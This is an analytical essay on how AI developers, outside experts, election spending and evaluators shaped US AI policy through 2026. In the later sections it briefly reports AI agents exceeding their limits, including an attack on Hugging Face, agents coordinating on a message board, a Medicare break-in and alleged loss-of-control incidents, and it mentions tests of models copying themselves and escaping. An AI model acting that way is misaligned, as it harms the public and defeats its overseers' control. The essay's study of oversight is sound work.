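The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, where Leading the Future set out to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on advanced AI. Bores lost, although the committee supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one opposing him. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, nevertheless describe him as buried by the industry's money. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total for the race, $21.3 million, which is over 40% of the $50.7 million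 the two networks spent on all the primaries.

The victory seems to have hurt the winners. OpenAI's employees protested, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he wouldn't give again. Both networks became much more cautious about the general election, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to its contested races. Campaign finance specialists told Sledge this was a response to the industry's unpopularity.

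Leading the Future made one large exception: its network spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican defending a Senate seat in South Carolina. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* gives a higher total for two linked committees. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so AI can't fully explain the result. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

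Candidates who accept a network's help don't always adopt its views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then supported the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But blocking a law takes fewer allies than passing one, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

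Both networks drew largely on technology fortunes, and each had a senior figure from a leading developer among its donors, so this was not a contest between developers and outside experts. Neither side is fully open about its money. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticises Public First Action for not naming its individual donors while passing money to super PACs, which have to name theirs. The industry's side also has non-profits that conceal their funding, though Transformer found none passing it on in the same way.

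Other companies and their owners spent money separately. Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026* describes how Meta set up its own committees to support candidates for state office who favour lenient rules. Musk put more than $445 million into the elections, nearly four times what the two AI networks spent together, although he had many goals besides AI policy.

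Public First's winners include Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind two of the AI bills discussed below, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's. From January 2027, Congress will therefore have members who have written AI laws. They may depend less on companies or professors to explain the subject.

### An experiment on legislators

Spending figures show who is trying to reach lawmakers but not what gets their attention. Schiff and Schiff (2023) tested what does in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. In late 2021, they worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in all 50 states.

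Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random, which combined three approaches with two themes. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The themes were technological competition and ethics. The competition story concerned America's rivalry with China, and the ethics story told how the police had wrongly arrested a man named Robert Williams because of faulty facial recognition. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

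Schiff and Schiff (2024) then counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. That difference was too small to show that stories work better, so they concluded that the two were equally effective. They also found that the ethical theme did as well as the competitive one in both parties.

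These increases are relative, so they can sound larger than they are. If, hypothetically, 30 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean about 40 responses and a 28% increase about 38. Few people click on unsolicited email, so the real gains may well have been about that small.

Clicks are also weak evidence of how legislators will vote. An assistant may have opened the email, and a legislator who attends a webinar may leave it opposed to what the host wanted. The experiment is therefore evidence about agenda setting, the first job that a leader of the conversation might do. It took place a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had thought little about AI and few had a reason to ignore an email about it.

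More importantly for the choice between developers and outsiders, the emails varied in content but all came from the same think tank. An identical email from OpenAI might have attracted more clicks because the company is famous, or fewer because legislators suspected a sales pitch.

Legislatures with full-time members and plenty of staff engaged much more than those that meet for a few weeks a year. Engagement was also much higher in states that hadn't yet passed any AI laws. An outside expert can cheaply reach a well-staffed, full-time legislature by email, but a part-time legislator with no staff probably needs a visit, which companies can more easily afford.

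A better test would measure legislators' decisions. In a study that wasn't about AI, Zelizer (2018), *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, came closer by giving randomly chosen state legislators research on proposals before them. A researcher could repeat it with an AI bill, having a developer brief half the offices and a university brief the other half from the same text, and then compare sponsorship between the two groups.

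### How companies shape policy

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what regulatory capture would look like and how companies might bring it about. Their paper, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, is the best-known study of companies' influence on American AI policy. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda setting, and 13 mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying. Ten described academic capture, meaning influence over researchers through funding and jobs, and nine mentioned control of information. Seven mentioned the status that officials attach to people from leading companies, and seven mentioned influence over the press.

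By this account, companies influence officials through more than open lobbying. An official who has read company-funded research, seen executives quoted in the news and admired their achievements may come to share the executives' view of the problem before any lobbyist contacts them.

The experts were mostly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. When companies warn about AI risk, though, the usual suspicion is that they want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Each concern could apply to different companies.

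The study can't show how often these things happen. It relies on seventeen people's accounts of what they had seen or suspected, and people who study AI policy are likely to know the literature on capture and notice examples of it. The interviews also took place before either election network existed and before the leading AI companies spent much on lobbying. Today's spending makes advocacy easier to document, but the subtler channels are still as hard to measure.

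Lawmakers' lack of expertise helps explain why companies have influence even when nobody intends any harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the people who know most, and in a fast-moving field those people work for dominant companies with a stake in the answer. It warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public can end up helping the companies instead. These claims rest on legal argument rather than measurement, and they support giving lawmakers other sources of expertise as well as passing fewer laws.

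In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff (2024) examined whether ordinary people influence what lawmakers discuss. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019, along with 1,477 from members of Congress, and tested whether a rise in one group's attention predicted a later rise in the other's. Congress tended to follow when the public tweeted more about AI in general or its economic effects, but not when the public tweeted more about ethics.

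Members of Congress mentioned ethics in 28% of their tweets on AI, as often as innovation, while the public mentioned it in only 5% of theirs. Somebody other than the tweeting public must have interested them in it. In *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) concluded that the early agenda was "primarily expert-driven", although experts can work for companies as well as universities. Voters' anger over data centres has probably made the public more influential since then.

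### The hearing of May 2023

Altman's first appearance before the Senate, on 16 May 2023, is a clear example of a developer taking the lead. He proposed a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the rules. He also called for audits by independent experts and for safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them before. When another senator asked about his pay, Altman said he earned enough for health insurance and owned no shares in OpenAI.

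Two other witnesses testified alongside him. Gary Marcus, a critic of the developers, also wanted a new agency. He called for a safety review, like the one for new medicines, before companies released a model widely, and for letting independent scientists examine the systems. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, preferred what she called precision regulation, which would restrict risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

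The head of OpenAI agreed with an outside critic on the main proposal and disagreed with the other company witness, so whether witnesses worked for a company did not predict their positions on it.

Congress didn't create the agency, and by the November 2026 midterms it still hadn't required developers to get a licence, even though members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills, according to a count that POGO cites. Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told a different Senate committee that making companies get government approval before releasing AI systems would be disastrous.

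Altman's critics see his change of position as proof that his first proposal was never serious. He could reply that the political situation and the competition with China had changed. Either way, a lawmaker who relied on him for policy guidance would have received opposite advice two years apart, while the question of extinction risk from AI was no closer to being settled.

### Two California bills

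California offers the closest thing to a comparison, because Senator Scott Wiener proposed two bills there on the same subject and only the second became law. The first, SB 1047 in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, from 2026, pay for an outside audit every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

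Outside experts were prominent on both sides. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, and the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, opposed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, some of whom worked for firms that opposed it.

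The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and size, when a smaller model used in a dangerous setting could be just as harmful. He then asked Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who leads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to guide a working group on what California should do.

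None of the three spoke for a leading developer, but Li had been a senior scientist at Google and had recently founded an AI company. Their June 2025 report recommended more safety disclosure by developers, a system for reporting incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and access for outsiders to test models.

Wiener built much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law omits SB 1047's annual audits and its special liability for disasters. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before the legislature's final vote, while OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal.

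SB 53 required much less than the first bill, so its signing doesn't show that the expert panel succeeded where campaigners had failed. A governor who disliked the first bill for its burdens might have signed the second without a panel, and the panel may have given him a respectable reason for what he already wanted to do. The situation in Washington had also changed. Technology companies had lobbied for a ban on state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it, which made it clear that states would go on legislating.

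In September 2026 AI companies were backing two more California bills on outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a proposal from Fathom, the group behind one of the polls on trust in independent experts. Its first version, from 2025, would have given developers some protection from lawsuits if they passed an independent body's checks. The companies' support would be evidence for Dean Baker's theory about what they want if the bill kept that protection, and evidence against it if not.

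### The briefings and the Accord

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Amodei's call for a slowdown, developers and outsiders took warnings about AI to governments. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September and told it that AI could put everyone at risk. Hinton briefed members of Congress.

Six days after the Security Council briefing, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump at the White House. They promised to put internal controls on the development of their systems, have their boards supervise it and bring in outside auditors. Infobae reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

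In 2023, Altman and Marcus both proposed to the Senate that outsiders be allowed to inspect the companies' work as part of a system of regulation. The Accord adopted the idea, but only as a promise that a company can abandon. It also fell short of the legal requirement that Amodei had asked for two weeks earlier.

The companies had far more influence over the Accord than outside experts did, because they were parties to it. Only Trump, who had rejected Amodei's plan earlier that month, signed on behalf of the public. But the warnings that made an agreement politically attractive had come partly from people the companies didn't control, including a former employee and the victims of attacks by the companies' agents.

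The government also required developers to provide information, rather than relying only on their promises. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas for information about safety incidents. After the midterms, Senator Ed Markey promised the technology companies many more subpoenas, according to Miller and colleagues.

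### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who spoke | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | Altman, Marcus, Montgomery | A licensing agency (Altman), an agency and safety reviews (Marcus), rules for risky uses (Montgomery) | No federal licence or agency by the 2026 midterms |
| SB 1047, 2024 | For: Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Musk. Against: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Li | Safety plans, audits, liability for disasters | Veto |
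| SB 53, 2025 | The working group, Anthropic | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Law |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | The heads of six companies | Internal controls, outside audits | A voluntary agreement |

These cases can't show that the choice of speaker caused the outcome. The speakers, proposals and political circumstances all differed from case to case, and four cases are far too few to separate their effects. Much of the persuasion also happened in private, so someone studying the hearings wouldn't know if a phone call had changed Newsom's mind.

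Companies also choose which bills to support, and this alone can make their support look powerful. Suppose a legislature considers ten mild bills and ten strict ones, and would pass six of the mild bills and one of the strict ones regardless of who endorses them. If companies endorse all the mild bills and none of the strict ones, 60% of the bills they endorse will pass, compared with only 10% of the rest. Their endorsement would appear to make a bill six times as likely to pass, even though it had no effect.

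The same problem affects experts. A governor can appoint panel members he expects to agree with him, and a committee chair can invite a professor who already supports the chair's bill.

Still, the cases rule out some simple theories. Lawmakers don't just do what executives tell them, since a famous developer asked Congress for regulation and didn't get it. Support from eminent outsiders isn't enough either, because a bill backed by some of the world's most respected AI scientists failed. The two measures that went through, SB 53 and the Accord, were both weaker than some of the most worried speakers had asked for, and both had the public support of at least one leading developer. That could mean developers have an informal veto, but it could equally mean that mild measures are easier to pass.

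A company's position on regulation in general is a poor guide to its position on a particular bill. A year after Altman asked for a licensing agency, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which required no licence, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Lawmakers will learn more about a developer's position by asking which clauses of a bill it would accept. They can ask the same of a professor, who may support safety in principle but have no view on how large a fine should be.

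## Ways to divide the work between developers and outsiders

When Altman testified before the Senate in May 2023, he described his company's models, warned about AI and proposed a way to regulate it. Different people can do these tasks. For example, a developer can disclose facts and let outsiders interpret them, much as a listed company opens its books to an auditor. How well this works depends on what the developer must disclose, who reviews it, and what the reviewers are allowed to tell the public.

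### The Asilomar meeting

Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, could escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked researchers to postpone the riskiest experiments, and they generally did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume them.

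They agreed to resume most of the research. The safest work needed little more than good laboratory practice, while the most dangerous work they allowed needed sealed facilities and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, would have to wait. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of American biology, turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed them over the next few years as the work began to look safer than people had feared.

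The scientists at Asilomar supplied the facts, interpreted them and recommended the policy. Some also had money at stake. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique three months before the meeting, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded Genentech the year after.

The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. A few months later Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, and that they had been making public policy in private. Scholars such as Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut have since also criticised the narrow agenda, which defined the problem as containment and left the public little else to discuss.

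In their favour, the scientists behind the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA raised the alarm before any accident, and the epidemics they feared never came. But Paul Berg, one of the organisers, doubted that anyone could repeat the meeting. He wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most researchers in the field had worked at public institutions in 1975 and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies. Working for a company is even more common among AI researchers. The National Institutes of Health could also refuse grants to anyone who broke its rules, and no funder has comparable power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

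### Panels that read the published evidence

The *International AI Safety Report* leaves interpretation to people outside the AI companies. According to the UK government's notice, Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026). Companies and civil society groups can review the report but don't decide its conclusions. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report, which carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent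 the views of any government or contributor.

When 100 experts summarise the existing evidence together, lawmakers get the judgement of a large group, which is harder to cherry-pick than the opinion of one friendly professor. However, this arrangement doesn't oblige developers to give the experts anything they haven't published. If a company has seen something alarming in an unreleased model and kept quiet, the group can miss it as easily as a single expert could.

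The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the same limitation, but its members are chosen more formally. More than 2,600 people applied for 40 places, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, according to the Inquirer. The secretary-general then proposed 40 names, which the General Assembly approved in February 2026. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, receive no pay.

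The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) requires two co-chairs, one of them from a developed country. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but this doesn't exclude company staff. The United Nations Information Center lists the private sector among the members' backgrounds, along with universities, civil society, governments and international organisations. The UN doesn't pay members, so they depend on other sources for their income.

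Governments have already disputed the panel's independence. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine saw a possible conflict of interest in an expert whom Russia had nominated. The United States objected to a selection process it called "nontransparent" and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can't make rules, so the United States would have ceded little authority to it, but these disputes may make it easier for an American senator to dismiss the panel's reports.

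### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, which would have been too late to catch the Hugging Face attack because it involved a model still in development. Tests of a finished model also show little about whether the company is monitoring its agents properly.

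When Amodei and Altman promised such access in September 2026, Amodei added that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

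Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the top tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still make redactions.

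On 16 November, OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations. Apollo's part is the easiest to compare with METR's work at Anthropic, because both companies and both evaluators have described the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from a few categories | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must know before a substantive talk with anyone else |
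| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything ruled out by technical, security or intellectual-property concerns |
| Company's power over reports | No veto, but redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redaction of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's right to reply | May say whether it thinks redactions were justified | May explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

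Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal.

The other three organisations have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models as they train, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He was glad that OpenAI had started the programme without being forced to, but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise.

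Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a more practical complaint to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the attack, and an evaluator who could see only finished test results might never have learned that. OpenAI answers that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

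Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the research teams. The magazine has its own conflict of interest, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

### What METR could publish

METR has already shown what an outsider with good access to Anthropic can do. In work that began before the September promise, its researchers spent about 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't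 the cause, and its best guess was that AI was. It also judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

This is the kind of company statistic that outsiders couldn't check before, but readers still can't check METR's work. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR said, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

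Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would also help other companies go faster, which would make the danger worse. Both reasons are plausible, and they apply to the same sentences. METR's right to comment on redactions helps readers see where evidence is missing, but readers can't tell from a redaction whether it protects the public or the company's lead.

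Redactions had mattered less in the spring, when METR assessed the risk of misbehaving agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A company can let an outsider describe how its agents misbehave without revealing much that would help a rival. Knowing the causes of its rapid progress would help rivals a great deal, so embedded evaluators will probably have the most trouble publishing evidence on the questions that matter most to competition between the companies.

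### Laws on audits, incidents and whistleblowers

Everything the evaluators have so far comes from agreements with developers. Illinois's SB 315 instead makes it a legal duty for developers to show their evidence to an auditor each year, report incidents to the authorities, and protect employees who raise concerns.

An annual audit works well for things that change slowly, such as whether a company follows its written safety procedures, but less well for sudden problems. An auditor who visited OpenAI every April would have missed both the Hugging Face attack and the warning signs before it. Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and if that standard is the company's own safety plan, a company can pass by following a weak plan.

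Incident reports are meant to fill the gap between audits, but their value depends on how an incident is defined. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". OpenAI took at least two weeks longer than that to report the Medicare break-in. However, the law defines these incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an agent that copies files from a statistics website might not qualify. Lawmakers who want to hear about warning signs have to ask for reports of incidents that harmed nobody.

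Developers and outsiders also have to decide who tells the public about incidents. In October, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for a body to set industry-wide containment standards and to register and publish serious incidents, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). They considered the companies' voluntary promises insufficient. Yann LeCun didn't sign because he thought recent incidents mostly pointed to engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, a public register would be useful, since engineers learn from published accounts of mistakes.

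A reporting duty works only if the company admits that an incident occurred, and often only employees can contradict a company that denies one. Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* notes that the staff behind the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter complained that they could not discuss practices that were questionable but legal.

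Another gap is that a law protecting employees who talk to regulators may not protect those who tell an embedded evaluator too much. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Outsiders can't judge whether the company was right, but employees who have watched colleagues lose their jobs will probably be careful with evaluators.

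Some outsiders test models that anyone can use, so they don't need inside access, but they still risk a lawsuit or a closed account if the developer dislikes what they do. Speakers at a 2024 workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) wanted a "safe harbor" for them, a legal protection like the one that already encourages people to look for security flaws in ordinary software. This would require little of developers and would protect researchers they would never have invited, though it wouldn't help with unreleased models.

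Courts can go further than any of these schemes because OpenAI can't simply decline to discuss the evidence in a lawsuit, as it can with an evaluator. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest that count.

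### Depending on the company for access and money

Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for access, whether or not anyone mentions it. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

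Payment also ties evaluators to developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly. The two already had a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) had announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use its models. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, so it may not be dependent in the strict sense, but it still has a partnership to protect. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published a letter opposing this sort of tie.

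One reply is that evaluators have spoken out despite depending on developers. METR needs Anthropic's cooperation, yet it said publicly that the company's risk report had understated how fast things were moving. This does support the reply, but it is a single case, and the finding wasn't entirely unwelcome to a company about to sell shares, because investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast.

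A better reply is to change who chooses and pays the evaluators. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested this with pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others re-check some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

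A government could charge AI developers a levy and assign the evaluators itself. This arrangement would be closer to bank supervision, which, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic cites as a model.

Auditing was easier in Gujarat in two ways. Someone can check a chimney's emissions by measuring them again, but AI test results often fail to predict what a system will do in the real world, according to researchers who spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random. METR's founder has said that it struggles to hire researchers even though it has the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A law requiring evaluators everywhere next year might mostly create work for consultancies.

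### Keeping up with the technology

Consensus reports take a long time to produce. The second International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, five months before the attack on Hugging Face, so a lawmaker who consulted it that autumn would have found nothing about one of the year's most important incidents. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* pointed readers to an article in which three of the report's writers, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, said that AI was advancing far too fast for an annual report to track, and explained why they had published an early update.

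Updates help, but 100 people can't agree on a text as fast as six can. METR was still examining Anthropic's data in late October and published its assessment on 5 November. It makes sense for evaluators to report on particular incidents and models, and for panels to take the slower questions, such as how well safeguards work in general or how much researchers agree. A panel's yearly report can also correct the impression left by a week of dramatic headlines. This division fails if evaluators can publish only their conclusions, because panels then have no evidence to weigh.

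### Panels nobody elected

Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar applies to all of these experts. Voters chose neither Bengio nor METR, and the UN's panel got its mandate from governments, some of them unelected. The usual defence is that experts only advise. This holds as long as they estimate how likely an AI agent is to escape and leave others to decide whether to accept that risk.

One option is to involve ordinary people, as Cambridge, Massachusetts, did soon after Asilomar. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held angry public hearings. The city asked for a pause and appointed a board of residents, most of them without any training in biology. They listened to scientists on both sides for months, then recommended letting the research proceed under the national rules with some extra precautions. The council made that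 law in 1977, so the city had agreed to a policy close to the one the biologists had reached.

Governments and companies have since tried similar methods on AI:

- In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each spent five days on whether an AI system should be accurate or able to explain its decisions. For medical decisions they generally preferred accuracy. For hiring and criminal justice they cared at least as much about explanations.
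- In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with the principles Anthropic already used.
- In March 2024, Taiwan's government brought about 450 people together online to discuss deepfake scams and other false information. A law passed that July made online platforms verify who was paying for advertisements, as many participants had wanted, although the government was already working on fraud.

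The British result is a good argument for asking outsiders. The jurors saw that the right balance between accuracy and explanation depended on what was at stake for the person affected, whereas an engineer might have looked for a single balance for every case.

These exercises also have weaknesses. The organizer picks the question and the witnesses, and can ignore the answer. Anthropic's participants could suggest how a chatbot should behave but had no say in whether to build a more powerful one. A few hundred people can't speak for a country the way a legislature can, so an assembly works best when it advises elected politicians. None of the three groups had to consider catastrophic risk, where the facts are much more disputed than for scam advertisements.

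An assembly on that subject would need to hear from both developers and outside experts, and members could question each in front of the other. Members would also need to know what the developers' newest models can do, but if a model were unreleased, they could judge only what its developer chose to show or was legally required to show. The residents of Cambridge, by contrast, were judging a laboratory that Harvard had openly proposed to build.
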